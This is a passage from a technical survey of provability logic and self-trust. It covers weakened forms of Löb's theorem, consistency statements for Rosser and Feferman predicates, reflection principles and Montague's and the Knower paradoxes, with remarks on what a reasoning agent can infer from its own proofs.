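3. T ⊢ □ψ → □(φ ∧ □ψ), by steps 1 and 2. So T ⊢ □ψ → φ, by the hypothesis with ψ for χ.
4. T proves ψ, then □ψ, then φ, as in lines 10 to 12.

With RM, the hypothesis follows from □φ → φ, and the result is Löb's theorem. Without RM, the hypothesis may be harder to satisfy than □φ → φ, but the two are still equivalent when φ is ⊥, because ⊥ ∧ □χ is equivalent to ⊥.

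### Weakening introspection

Although Löb's theorem can fail if 4 is dropped, it survives when a weaker axiom takes the place of 4. Write □ⁿφ for φ preceded by n boxes, and consider the axiom

□φ → □ⁿ⁺¹φ.

The weaker axiom is □φ → □ⁿ⁺¹φ. For n = 1, it is axiom 4. For n = 2, it is □φ → □□□φ, which does not guarantee □□φ when □φ holds. Suppose that T ⊢ □ⁿφ → φ, and that Nec, K and the weaker axiom hold.

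1. T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ⁿψ → φ), for a new fixed point ψ.
2. T ⊢ □ψ → (□ⁿ⁺¹ψ → □φ), by Nec and K.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → □ⁿ⁺¹ψ, by the weaker axiom. So T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
4. T ⊢ □ⁿψ → □ⁿφ, by n − 1 uses of RM.
5. T ⊢ □ⁿψ → φ, by the hypothesis. So T ⊢ ψ, by step 1.
6. T ⊢ □ⁿψ, by n uses of Nec. So T ⊢ φ, by step 5.

Thus if T ⊢ □ⁿφ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. The ordinary theorem follows, because if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then applying RM repeatedly gives □□φ → □φ, □□□φ → □□φ and so on, and chaining these implications gives □ⁿφ → φ. Kurahashi (2025) proves the ordinary theorem from K and an even weaker axiom, □ⁿφ → □ⁿ⁺ᵏφ, for any n, k ≥ 1. An agent with this weaker introspection therefore faces the same restriction on □φ → φ as an agent with axiom 4.

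What becomes weaker is the internal form. Step 3 and the fixed point yield only

□(□ⁿφ → φ) → □φ.

The chain from □ⁿφ to φ no longer works, because it used Nec to add boxes to the hypothesis. Nec applies when T has proved □φ → φ, but without 4, □(□φ → φ) does not imply □□(□φ → φ).

A small Kripke model shows the difference. World a has access only to b, b only to c, and c to no world. No path has three steps, so □□□φ is true everywhere and the weaker axiom holds for n = 2. Let p be false at b and c. Then □p is false at b, so □p → p is true there, and □(□p → p) is true at a. But □p is false at a, so the ordinary internal form fails. The model still has the fixed point ψ, whose truth value can be worked out at c, then at b, then at a, so a missing fixed point does not explain the failure.

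Lorenzo Sacchetti introduced the logics that add the weaker internal forms to K, one for each n ≥ 2. *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (Kurahashi and Okawa, 2018) shows that each of these logics proves the corresponding axiom □φ → □ⁿ⁺¹φ, by an argument like the one for 4 in GL. It also proves a Löb-like rule for these logics: if the conjunction of □φ, □□φ and so on up to □ⁿφ provably implies φ, then φ is provable. The paper then gives a procedure for constructing a fixed point of any modal formula A(p) in which p occurs only inside boxes. GL also has such fixed points, and they are often simpler. For example, a fixed point of □A(p) in GL is □A(⊤), where ⊤ is a tautology.

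These logics also describe actual provability predicates. For each n ≥ 2, Kurahashi found a predicate whose laws are exactly those of Sacchetti's logic. These predicates have the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …", which is more complex than "there is a proof", so a finite calculation cannot in general confirm that one holds of a sentence. For the broader family of axioms □ⁿφ → □ⁿ⁺ᵏφ, Kurahashi leaves open which internal form corresponds to each axiom and whether predicates of the simpler form can have the resulting logics.

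### Payor's proof

James Payor, after whom Payor's lemma is named, gave another proof of Löb's theorem. It came out of work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. The proof uses a sentence X that is equivalent to the statement that X → φ is provable. If X stands for the activation of some mechanism, the mechanism activates exactly when there is a proof that its activation would make φ true. Suppose again that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

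1. T ⊢ X ↔ □(X → φ), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. T ⊢ X → (□X → □φ), by step 1 and K.
3. T ⊢ X → □□(X → φ), by step 1 and 4.
4. T ⊢ X → □X, by step 3, because step 1 and RM turn □□(X → φ) into □X.
5. T ⊢ X → □φ, by steps 2 and 4. So T ⊢ X → φ, by the hypothesis.
6. T ⊢ □(X → φ), by Nec. So T ⊢ X, by step 1.
7. T ⊢ φ, by steps 5 and 6.

Like the standard proof, this one uses fixed points, Nec, K and 4. It also needs contraction, because step 5 uses X twice. The two proofs are closely related. Let ψ be the sentence X → φ. By step 1, X is equivalent to □ψ, so ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. This makes ψ a fixed point of the kind used in the standard proof. The key step X → □X corresponds to □ψ → □□ψ, an instance of 4. Payor's lemma avoids fixed points, K and 4, but it starts from a stronger hypothesis than □φ → φ.

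## Proving one's own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. If T proves ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, then T proves ⊥. So a consistent theory cannot prove ¬□⊥ if its provability predicate satisfies Nec, K and 4. The internal form of Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, so T also proves that, if it is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.

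Whether a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency depends on which predicate □ stands for and which sentence about □ expresses consistency. The common summary of the theorem, "no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency", leaves out both choices. The usual consistency sentences are provably equivalent when □ is ordinary provability in PA, but they may not be for other predicates, and a consistent theory can then prove some of these sentences.

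### Four statements of consistency

| Name | Content |
|---|---|
| Universal statement | One sentence: "no formula is provable together with its negation" |
| Schema | ¬(□φ ∧ □¬φ), a separate sentence for each φ |
| ¬□⊥ | "⊥ is not provable" |
| Gödel's statement | "Some formula is not provable" |

Gödel stated the second theorem for the last of these. Hilbert and Bernays, who published the first detailed proof in 1939, used the universal statement. Löb's conditions are usually paired with ¬□⊥. Kurahashi added the schema at a referee's suggestion.

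The table lists the statements from strongest to weakest. The universal statement implies every instance of the schema. The instance for ⊥ implies ¬□⊥, because Nec gives □¬⊥. If ⊥ is not provable, then some formula is not provable. A weaker statement is easier to prove, so making it unprovable requires stronger conditions on □.

K makes the schema equivalent to ¬□⊥. With Nec and K, □φ and □¬φ together imply □⊥, because φ and ¬φ together imply ⊥. RM alone is not enough, because this step combines two provable sentences.

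### Three versions of the theorem from one sentence

Gödel's sentence G, for which T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, shows where each law matters. A consistent theory with Nec does not prove G, so it does not prove anything that implies G either. Axiom 4 gives T ⊢ □G → □□G. The next step depends on which other laws hold:

- If □ satisfies E (provably equivalent sentences have provably equivalent boxes), then □□G is equivalent to □¬G, because □G is equivalent to ¬G. So □G implies □G ∧ □¬G. The schema's instance for G therefore implies ¬□G, and hence G, so T does not prove that instance.
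- If □ satisfies C (aggregation), then □G implies □(G ∧ □G), although T refutes G ∧ □G. Suppose that T obeyed the Rosser rule: if T ⊢ ¬φ, then T ⊢ ¬□φ. T would then prove ¬□(G ∧ □G), hence ¬□G, and hence G. So T does not obey the Rosser rule.
- If □ satisfies both, then □(G ∧ □G) is equivalent to □⊥, because G ∧ □G is equivalent to ⊥. So □G implies □⊥, which means that ¬□⊥ implies G, and T does not prove ¬□⊥.

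Kogure credits these results to Kurahashi. Given Nec, K implies both C and E, so the last result covers the standard theorem.

### Which conditions make which statement unprovable

The table below follows Kurahashi's classification of the versions of the theorem that different logicians had proved, with the schema added from later work. A sentence is "checkable" if a finite calculation can decide it, and existential if it says that some number has a checkable property. The last column shows whether the result requires □ to have existential form, as "there is a proof of φ" does.

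| Source | Conditions | T does not prove | Existential form required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and Bernays | RM; if "every number has property P" is provable, so is each instance; true checkable statements are provable, with variables allowed | Universal statement | Yes |
| Löb | Nec, K, 4 | ¬□⊥ | No |
| Jeroslow | Nec; φ → □φ for every existential sentence φ | Schema | Yes |
| Montagna | Nec; K as one statement about all formulas; "every logical axiom is provable" | Gödel's statement | Yes |
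| Buchholz | Nec and K for formulas with variables | ¬□⊥ | Yes |
| Kurahashi | Nec, RM, 4 | Schema | No |
| Kurahashi | Nec; if pure logic proves φ, then □φ, for each φ | Universal statement | Yes |
| Kurahashi | Nec; RM for formulas with variables | Schema | Yes |

Löb's conditions are not enough to make Gödel's consistency statement, "some formula is not provable", unprovable. Kurahashi constructs a predicate that satisfies all of them, yet PA proves the statement for that predicate. The predicate accepts a proof of φ unless an earlier proof of a contradiction has a code smaller than φ's level of quantifier complexity. For any particular φ, PA proves that none of the finitely many numbers below that level codes a proof of a contradiction. So PA proves that the new predicate agrees with ordinary provability on φ, and the new predicate inherits Nec, K and 4.

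PA nevertheless proves Gödel's statement, and the proof has two cases. If T is consistent, ⊥ is not provable. If T is inconsistent, some z codes a proof of a contradiction, and no formula of complexity above z satisfies the predicate. Either way, some formula is not provable in the predicate's sense. Montagna's conditions block this argument because they include laws about all formulas at once, and these laws make Gödel's statement equivalent to the universal statement.

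### Combinations of laws that can occur

Two papers from November 2025 settled many of the remaining cases by proving completeness theorems. Each theorem gives a provability predicate that obeys exactly the laws of a given modal logic. Kogure and Kurahashi start from the logic N, which has tautologies, modus ponens and Nec but no other law for the box. They add either ¬□⊥ or the schema, with and without axiom 4, and find a predicate for each of the four resulting logics. Kogure does the same for several logics with the rule E. In the next table, "yes" means that T proves the statement for at least one predicate with the listed laws.

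| Laws in addition to Nec | Can T prove ¬□⊥? | Can T prove the schema? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Yes |
| RM | Yes | Yes |
| K | Yes | Yes |
| RM and 4 | Yes | No |
| C and 4 | Yes | No |
| C, E and 4 | No | No |

Axiom 4 alone therefore does not prevent a theory from proving its own consistency, even when consistency is expressed by the schema. The predicate for the logic with both 4 and the schema was the hardest to construct. Arai had already built a Rosser predicate with these two properties, but it treats φ and ¬¬φ alike and so satisfies an extra law, □¬¬φ ↔ □φ. Kogure and Kurahashi avoided this law by applying Arai's method only to formulas that are not translations of modal formulas.

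Nobody knows whether a matching predicate exists for the logic with just Nec, E and 4. Kogure and Kurahashi point out that if none exists, the fixed-point lemma may yield a new law from E and 4, much as it yields Löb's theorem from K and 4.

### Rosser predicates

A Rosser predicate □ᴿ does not count a proof of φ if a proof of ¬φ comes earlier. PA therefore proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ just by checking that no proof of ⊥ comes before a known proof of ¬⊥. This check does not show whether a proof of ⊥ comes later.

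Since PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ for every Rosser predicate, no Rosser predicate can satisfy both K and 4. Guaspari and Solovay found some that satisfy neither. Which laws a Rosser predicate satisfies depends on the order in which proofs appear, and logicians can choose this order to obtain the laws they want. Kurahashi constructed three examples, called A, B and C in the following table. For comparison, the table also includes Mostowski's predicate, which accepts every proof except a proof of ⊥, and Feferman's, described below.

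| Predicate | K | RM | 4 | Universal statement | Schema | ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary provability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not provable | Not provable | Not provable |
| Rosser A | Yes | Yes | No | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| Rosser B | Yes | Yes | No | Not provable | Provable | Provable |
| Rosser C | No | Yes | Yes | Not provable | Not provable | Provable |
| Feferman | Yes | Yes | No | Provable | Provable | Provable |
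| Mostowski | No | No | Yes | Not provable | Not provable | Provable |

The construction of Rosser A covers the case where T is inconsistent. A procedure lists the theorems of T in the usual order, and at each stage it checks whether some assignment of truth values makes all the theorems listed so far true. If the check fails, the procedure goes back to an assignment that worked for the earlier theorems and extends it to all formulas. It then lists every formula, placing each one that is true under the assignment ahead of its negation. The Rosser predicate for this list holds for exactly the formulas that are true under the assignment. These formulas are closed under modus ponens and never include both φ and ¬φ.

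If T is consistent, the check never fails and the list is the ordinary one. PA proves K and the universal statement whether or not T is consistent.

### Feferman's predicate

Solomon Feferman's predicate keeps the ordinary definition of proof but counts a formula as an axiom only if it is an axiom of T and all the axioms with codes up to its own are jointly consistent. Every axiom of T meets this condition, and T can prove this for each one because a consistent theory that extends PA proves the consistency of each finite part of itself, so Nec still holds.

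PA proves that this predicate is consistent because any proof uses finitely many axioms, and the one with the largest code counts only if the axioms up to that point are consistent. The proof therefore cannot end in a contradiction.

K, and with it RM, holds because proofs still combine in the usual way. Axiom 4 fails because □φ no longer has existential form, since confirming that an axiom counts would require ruling out infinitely many possible proofs of a contradiction. Feferman's predicate satisfies the conditions of Hilbert and Bernays, Jeroslow, Montagna and Buchholz, and the only reason their theorems don't apply to it is that it lacks existential form.

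### What such a proof is worth to an agent

If an agent's axioms contradict each other, but only through a very long proof, PA still proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ for that agent. The statement is true, because the short proof of ¬⊥ comes first. Yet the agent has ordinary proofs of both "this action is safe" and "this action is not safe". The Rosser predicate accepts whichever statement has the proof with the smaller code, so a different coding could change which one it accepts. The proof of ¬□ᴿ⊥ therefore shows that the Rosser predicate rejects ⊥, but gives almost no information about whether the axioms are consistent.

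Rosser A offers a little more, since the formulas it accepts are consistent under propositional logic. PA also proves that every checkable sentence Rosser A accepts is true, but an agent could settle any particular such sentence by calculation. Feferman's predicate has a different drawback, which is that an agent with inconsistent axioms would need to know where the contradiction arises to tell which axioms still count.

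A proof of ordinary consistency would not reassure an agent that doubts its own consistency either, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including ¬□⊥. But because of the second theorem, the agent lacks a premise that it could use in other arguments. For example, it needs an instance of the schema to infer from "there is a proof that this action is safe" that there is no proof that the action is unsafe. Rosser A and B provide this instance but lack axiom 4, so the agent cannot in general infer that a provable sentence is provably provable. Rosser C satisfies 4 and proves ¬□⊥, but does not prove every instance of the schema. Even the full schema would not let the agent infer that the action is safe, since a consistent theory can prove false sentences.

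### Kreisel's condition and the absorption law

Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, compares Löb's conditions with two other tests of a provability predicate. Kreisel's condition requires that T ⊢ □φ exactly when T ⊢ φ, which is Nec together with its converse. Feferman's condition requires the standard definition of proof but allows any formula that correctly identifies the axioms. Visser gives examples of all eight combinations of meeting and failing the three tests, so none follows from the other two.

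Kreisel's condition requires only that, for each sentence φ, T proves □φ exactly when T proves φ. Rosser's and Feferman's predicates for PA both meet this condition, so it cannot yield the second theorem by itself. Löb's conditions do not guarantee Kreisel's condition, since PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves □⊥ but not ⊥.

Visser asks whether one predicate △ can meet both sets of conditions even when T is unsound, and whether T can verify that it does. The most direct way to express Kreisel's condition inside T would be △△φ ↔ △φ, but no consistent theory can have this along with Löb's conditions and Kreisel's:

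1. Suppose T ⊢ △△⊥ → △⊥.
2. Then T ⊢ △⊥, by Löb's theorem applied to the sentence △⊥.
3. Then T ⊢ ⊥, by Kreisel's condition.

Visser's solution uses two predicates, □ for ordinary provability and △ for a more cautious kind. T can then prove □△φ ↔ □φ. The direction □△φ → □φ, called the absorption law, means that if T proves φ is △-provable, then T proves φ. The converse, □φ → □△φ, is called the emission law.

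The cautious predicate accepts a proof only if the proof is no larger than some bound x that passes a test. The test is that every existential sentence with a code and a proof no larger than x is true. Every bound passes if T is sound, while large enough bounds fail if T is unsound. Even then, T proves that each particular bound passes, because it proves each of the finitely many existential sentences involved. So T can prove △φ for each of its theorems φ, as Nec requires. Logicians call predicates of this kind slow provability predicates.

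The absorption law is an addition to Löb's conditions, which △ still satisfies, so a consistent T still cannot prove ¬△⊥. An agent gains a notion of provability that it can apply reliably even if some of its axioms are false, because whenever it proves △φ, it can also prove φ.

### Are Löb's conditions part of what "provable" means?

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen based a challenge on the choice of predicate and called it the Stability Problem. To justify the usual reading of the second theorem, one must find conditions met by every sentence that can reasonably be said to express T's consistency, and then show that T, if consistent, proves no sentence that meets them, rather than show only that one such sentence is unprovable.

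The standard answer is that a formula expresses provability only if it satisfies Löb's conditions. Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, quotes Verena Huber-Dyson's description of them as "minimal requirements that a meaningful concept of theoremhood ought to satisfy". On this view, Rosser's and Feferman's predicates pick out the provable sentences but do not express provability, so they are not counterexamples. Detlefsen denied that the conditions are necessary. One of his arguments targets a common justification of axiom 4 when one theory describes the proofs of another. Grabmayr notes that this argument relies on the two theories being different, so it does not carry over directly to a theory that describes its own proofs. Grabmayr adopts the standard view without trying to settle the dispute.

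Grabmayr finds another gap in the standard answer, which is that the conditions depend on how formulas are coded. Suppose a coding gives even numbers to the theorems of T and odd numbers to all other formulas. Then "x is even" satisfies Nec, K and 4, and T proves by arithmetic that the code of ⊥ is odd. The second theorem fails for this coding because it is not computable and the fixed-point lemma is not available for it. Grabmayr argues that an acceptable coding must be computable, and proves that the second theorem holds for every acceptable coding.

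The dispute over meaning matters less to an agent than to a philosopher of mathematics. Visser observes that, given modest arithmetic, a predicate satisfies Löb's conditions if it uses the standard definition of proof and a sufficiently simple test for axioms. An agent that describes its own theorem prover this way is therefore subject to the second theorem, however the dispute is settled. It can avoid the theorem by adopting a Rosser or Feferman predicate, but it must then decide whether to act on every proof it finds or only on those that meet the predicate's extra condition.

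## Asserting that one's own proofs or knowledge are true

To infer "this action is safe" from "there is a proof that this action is safe", an agent generally needs a reflection principle, which lets it infer a sentence from the fact that the sentence is provable. A proof of the agent's own consistency is generally not enough. Löb's theorem limits the reflection that a theory can prove about itself. Montague's theorem has weaker assumptions and limits the reflection that an agent can consistently assume.

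### Local and uniform reflection

Local reflection for T is the reflection schema, with one sentence □φ → φ for each sentence φ. Uniform reflection extends the schema to formulas with a free variable:

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)).

Here □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral for x into φ. Uniform reflection implies local reflection. Local reflection implies consistency because its instance for ⊥, □⊥ → ⊥, is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

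Consistency does not imply local reflection. Suppose T + ¬□⊥ proved every instance of □φ → φ. It would then prove □□⊥ → □⊥, and therefore ¬□□⊥. But ¬□□⊥ means that T does not refute ¬□⊥, or equivalently that T + ¬□⊥ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬□⊥ cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent.

Uniform reflection is stronger than local reflection because it can turn separate proofs for each number into one general statement. For example, it can yield induction. For each number n, even a weak theory proves, by applying modus ponens n times, that if 0 has property P, and the successor of any number with P also has P, then n has P. If the theory can prove that such a proof exists for every n, uniform reflection yields the induction axiom for P. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) cites a theorem by Daniel Leivant that matches restricted forms of induction with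 restricted forms of reflection over primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA.

Consistency is enough, however, for sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check P for any given number. A consistent theory proves no false sentence of this form. PA can prove this, so ¬□⊥ implies □φ → φ for every such φ. An agent that assumed ¬□⊥ could therefore trust proofs that a program is safe, if "safe" means that the program never enters a bad state and a calculation can check each step.

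By Löb's theorem, however, T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, so a consistent T cannot prove the whole schema.

### The tower of theories

An agent can still add reflection for T as a set of new axioms. The resulting theory T₁ proves that T is consistent and can infer φ from the statement that T proves φ. But □ in the new axioms still refers to proofs in T, so T₁ does not have reflection for its own proofs. Adding that reflection gives T₂, and so on. As *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains, the construction continues through the transfinite ordinals. Each successor stage adds uniform reflection for the stage before it, and each limit stage combines all the earlier ones.

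The first limit stage, T_ω, proves reflection for each Tₙ. Any proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some Tₙ. Still, T_ω does not prove reflection for itself, because it cannot combine its separate results about each Tₙ into one statement about all of them. No consistent stage proves reflection for itself. An agent can trust the proofs of successors that reason in lower stages, but each generation then reasons in a weaker theory than the last.

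Alan Turing studied towers of this kind in 1939, using local reflection, and conjectured that they would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Feferman refuted this conjecture in 1962 but showed that, with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage of a suitable tower over PA.

An agent cannot use this result to discover all arithmetical truths, because the choice of tower can already contain the answer. As a simplified example, suppose that every number has a checkable property P, but PA cannot prove it. One can describe the axioms of PA by the condition "x is an axiom of PA, or some number up to x lacks P". Since no number lacks P, this condition picks out exactly the axioms of PA. If some number did lack P, every formula with a large enough code would count as an axiom, including contradictions.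 PA can therefore prove that if the theory described by this condition is consistent, every number has P. Adding the consistency statement to PA then proves that every number has P, but one must already know this to be sure that the description is correct.

Turing's and Feferman's proofs also rely on non-standard descriptions of axioms. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* notes that Feferman emphasised that the theorem has limited epistemic significance. An agent that climbs the tower needs an independent reason to trust the description of each stage.

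### Trusting proofs by a rule or one at a time

Instead of assuming □φ → φ, an agent could follow a rule that it may conclude φ once it has proved □φ. The rule is the converse of Nec. It applies only to theorems, so the agent cannot suppose □φ, apply the rule and then derive □φ → φ. Löb's theorem therefore does not make the rule inconsistent.

If PA is sound, it already proves φ whenever it proves □φ, so the rule that infers φ from □φ adds no theorems. But the rule can make an unsound theory inconsistent. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves □⊥, and the rule would then give ⊥. PA also cannot prove that the rule is safe, because it would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □⊥, which is false if PA is sound.

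Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs provides another form of trust. It replaces □F with t:F, which means "t is a proof of F", and has the explicit reflection axiom t:F → F. Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, explains why PA proves each instance:

1. If t is a proof of F, then PA proves F, and so it proves t:F → F.
2. If t is not a proof of F, PA can verify this by calculation. It proves ¬(t:F), and so again it proves t:F → F.

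This argument requires only that PA can check any given candidate proof. It does not use Nec, K or 4, and Löb's theorem does not block it. But PA cannot in general prove "for every t, if t is a proof of F, then F", because this is equivalent to □F → F. An agent can therefore trust any proof it has checked, but it cannot in general infer F from knowing only that some proof of F exists.

Nogina also studies principles that combine explicit proofs with provability. One is □(t:F) → F, which lets the agent conclude F from knowing only that T proves that t is a proof of F. This principle is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Taking F = ⊥ shows that it implies ¬□⊥, because PA refutes t:⊥ for each t. Conversely, if T proves t:F but F is false, then t is not a proof of F, so T can also prove ¬(t:F) by calculation and is inconsistent. With k boxes in front of t:F, the principle is equivalent to ¬□ᵏ⊥. These principles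 become strictly stronger as k increases, but all are weaker than local reflection.

Self-reference can lead to inconsistency even with explicit reflection. Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox*, shows that the Logic of Proofs becomes inconsistent if it has a sentence δ equivalent to ¬(x:δ), where x can stand for any proof. Arithmetic has no such sentence, but for each number n it has a sentence Dₙ equivalent to "n is not a proof of Dₙ". PA proves Dₙ by checking that n is not a proof of it, and the resulting proof has a code other than n. Explicit reflection is therefore safe in PA but may not be in a logic of proofs with unrestricted fixed points.

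### Montague's theorem

The tower gives each theory reflection for an earlier one. An agent might instead use a single predicate □ for everything it can prove or know, and assume □φ → φ for every φ. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that this is inconsistent if □ also satisfies Nec and the agent has enough arithmetic for the fixed-point lemma. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to ¬□λ.

| Line | The agent proves | Reason |
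|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ ↔ ¬□λ | Fixed point |
| 2 | □λ → λ | Reflection |
| 3 | □λ → ¬□λ | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬□λ | Line 3 |
| 5 | λ | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □λ | Nec |
| 7 | ⊥ | Lines 4 and 6 |

The proof resembles Tarski's. As Ghari points out, Montague's theorem generalises Tarski's, because any predicate that satisfies Tarski's biconditionals also satisfies reflection and Nec. The proof uses contraction in the step from line 3 to line 4 but does not need the law of excluded middle.

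Each of the three main assumptions is necessary. Ordinary provability satisfies Nec and has fixed points, but PA does not prove reflection for it. Solovay's logic GLS adds □φ → φ to the theorems of GL and is consistent because it allows Nec only for theorems of GL. The modal logic S5, discussed below, has reflection and Nec but no sentence like λ.

The tower avoids the contradiction in much the same way as GLS. Let □ stand for provability in T, and let T₁ be T with reflection added. T₁ proves λ as in lines 1 to 5. But line 6 then establishes only that λ is provable in T₁, and the contradiction requires λ to be provable in T.

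Given K and 4 as well as Nec, Löb's theorem would also make the reflection schema inconsistent, since φ would follow from every □φ → φ. Montague's theorem reaches a contradiction without K or 4, so it also applies to Rosser predicates for which Löb's theorem fails. Kogure and Kurahashi similarly conclude that no normal modal logic that includes □φ → φ is the exact logic of a provability predicate. By contrast, the weaker axiom ¬(□φ ∧ □¬φ), together with K and Nec, gives the exact logic of some Rosser predicates. An agent can consistently hold that it never believes both a sentence and its negation, but not that all its beliefs are true.

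Montague's theorem rules out less than Löb's in another respect, because its proof uses reflection only for λ. If K or 4 fails, the agent may therefore be able to keep reflection for some sentences it has not proved, as it can for ⊥ with a Rosser predicate.

### The paradox of the Knower

The paradox of the Knower reaches a similar contradiction from assumptions about knowledge. David Kaplan and Montague published it in 1960, in connection with the puzzle of a surprise exam that students supposedly cannot foresee. de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, reconstruct the original version, whose central sentence is equivalent to "the agent knows that this sentence is false". The following version instead uses λ, with □ now standing for knowledge. It makes three assumptions:

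- **Factivity:** □φ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **Known factivity:** □(□φ → φ). The agent knows each instance of factivity.
- **Single-premise closure:** If arithmetic proves φ → ψ, then □φ → □ψ.

Lines 1 to 5 of Montague's proof derive λ from the single premise □λ → λ. The agent knows this premise by known factivity, so by closure it knows λ. Then λ is true by factivity, so the agent does not know λ.

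Known factivity and closure together take the place of Nec. The closure assumption is a form of RM and, as de Vos and colleagues point out, is not an instance of K. Jerzak's *Non-Classical Knowledge* (2017) adds that familiar objections to closure do not apply, because they concern the risk of error that accumulates when someone combines many premises. The objection that nobody knows all the consequences of what they know does not apply either, because, as *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* notes, the agent only needs to know the conclusion of one explicitly given proof.

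Almost nobody wants to give up factivity, so the debate has mostly been about the other two assumptions. Stephen Maitzen argued in 1998 for giving up closure. Cross (2001), in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure*, replied with a version of the paradox that does not assume closure. It replaces "the agent knows φ" with "φ follows from something the agent knows", written □*φ. This predicate satisfies closure by definition, even if knowledge does not. Let μ be equivalent to ¬□*μ.

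1. If □*μ → μ, then μ, by the same reasoning as before.
2. Suppose that the agent knows □*μ → μ. Then μ follows from something it knows, so □*μ holds.
3. If □*μ → μ is also true, then μ is true, and so □*μ is false.

On this view, the problem comes from assuming that the agent knows the relevant instance of factivity. But someone who rejects closure can question that assumption too. The principle that everything derivable from knowledge is true seems to rest on the principles that knowledge is true and that derivations preserve truth. An agent might know both without knowing what follows from them. Jerzak reports that Gabriel Uzquiano answered Cross in 2004 by suggesting that closure might still be at fault. Cross's version shows that rejecting closure alone does not solve the problem, but it does not show that closure is correct.

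For a theorem prover, known factivity is the easier assumption to give up. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that weakening it can restore consistency without giving up factivity itself. It also notes that some presentations assume known factivity without stating it, by taking factivity as an axiom and allowing Nec. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) defends weakening known factivity with a distinction from a lecture by Gödel. A mathematician might become convinced on empirical grounds that mathematics is sound, yet doubt that anyone can prove this mathematically. Similarly, the designer of an agent may have good reason to think that the agent's theorems are true even though the agent cannot prove it.

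*The Paradox of the Knower revisited* connects the choice to what "knowledge" means. It describes a "thin" concept that is separate from evidence and justification and a "thick" one that resembles mathematical provability, and argues that the paradox concerns the thick one. If so, rejecting known factivity is reasonable, since provability in PA also lacks it.

Two other proposals keep more of the assumptions. Jerzak keeps all three but weakens classical logic, so that deriving a contradiction from □λ no longer establishes ¬□λ. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) keeps Nec and uses a separate truth predicate to express factivity as "if the agent knows φ, then φ is true". By Montague's theorem, such a theory cannot also allow the step from "φ is true" to φ for every φ, so part of the difficulty moves from the knowledge predicate to the truth predicate.

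### Why S4 and S5 are consistent without fixed points

S4 and S5 are standard logics of knowledge. S4 consists of K, Nec, 4 and the axiom T (□φ → φ). S5 adds negative introspection, ¬□φ → □¬□φ. The single-world model used earlier to show why Löb's theorem needs fixed points has no sentence like λ, and all the laws of S4 and S5 hold in it, so both logics are consistent.

In these logics □ is an operator, which attaches to a formula to make another formula. A predicate instead applies to the name or code of a sentence, which lets the fixed-point lemma supply λ. According to Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, the "current wisdom" is that the paradox forces logicians to treat knowledge and necessity as operators. But Jerzak points out that an ordinary operator cannot express "John knows everything that Sally knows", which generalises over sentences.

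Treating knowledge as an operator does not guarantee consistency either, because one can add fixed points to an operator logic as axioms. Ghari uses Montague's proof to show that any modal logic with Nec and □φ → φ becomes inconsistent if it has a fixed point for every formula whose variable occurs only inside boxes. By contrast, adding these fixed points to K4 gives a consistent logic whose theorems without the new fixed-point symbols are exactly those of GL.

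Ghari notes that S4 and S5 remain consistent with the fixed points of the modal μ-calculus, a logic used in computer science. In this logic, a formula A(p) has a fixed point only if p is positive, meaning that each occurrence of p is under an even number of negations. The formula ¬□p has p under one negation, so the μ-calculus does not provide λ. It can, however, define common knowledge of φ as a sentence C equivalent to "φ, and everyone knows C". The conflict therefore depends on which self-referential sentences are available, not simply on whether □ is an operator or a predicate.

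### Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) asks which logics of knowledge and belief suit agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach defines a logic as crashing if it derives Löb's theorem for an operator that also satisfies either □φ → φ or the consistency axiom ¬(□φ ∧ □¬φ), and argues that four standard logics crash.

| Logic | What it describes | Source of axiom 4 | Axiom that conflicts with Löb's theorem |
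|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Follows from truth and negative introspection | Truth, □φ → φ |
| S4 | Knowledge | Assumed | Truth |
| Kraus and Lehmann's logic | Knowledge and belief | Follows for both operators | Truth for knowledge, consistency for belief |
| KD45 | Belief | Assumed | Consistency |

These conclusions are correct given a Löb sentence. Ahrenbach argues that defenders of the standard logics cannot simply exclude such sentences, because humans understand them and common knowledge is self-referential. The point about common knowledge is weak, since common knowledge needs only a positive fixed point, which S5 can have. The point about human understanding is stronger for an agent that can do arithmetic about its own sentences, provided it expresses knowledge or belief as a predicate.

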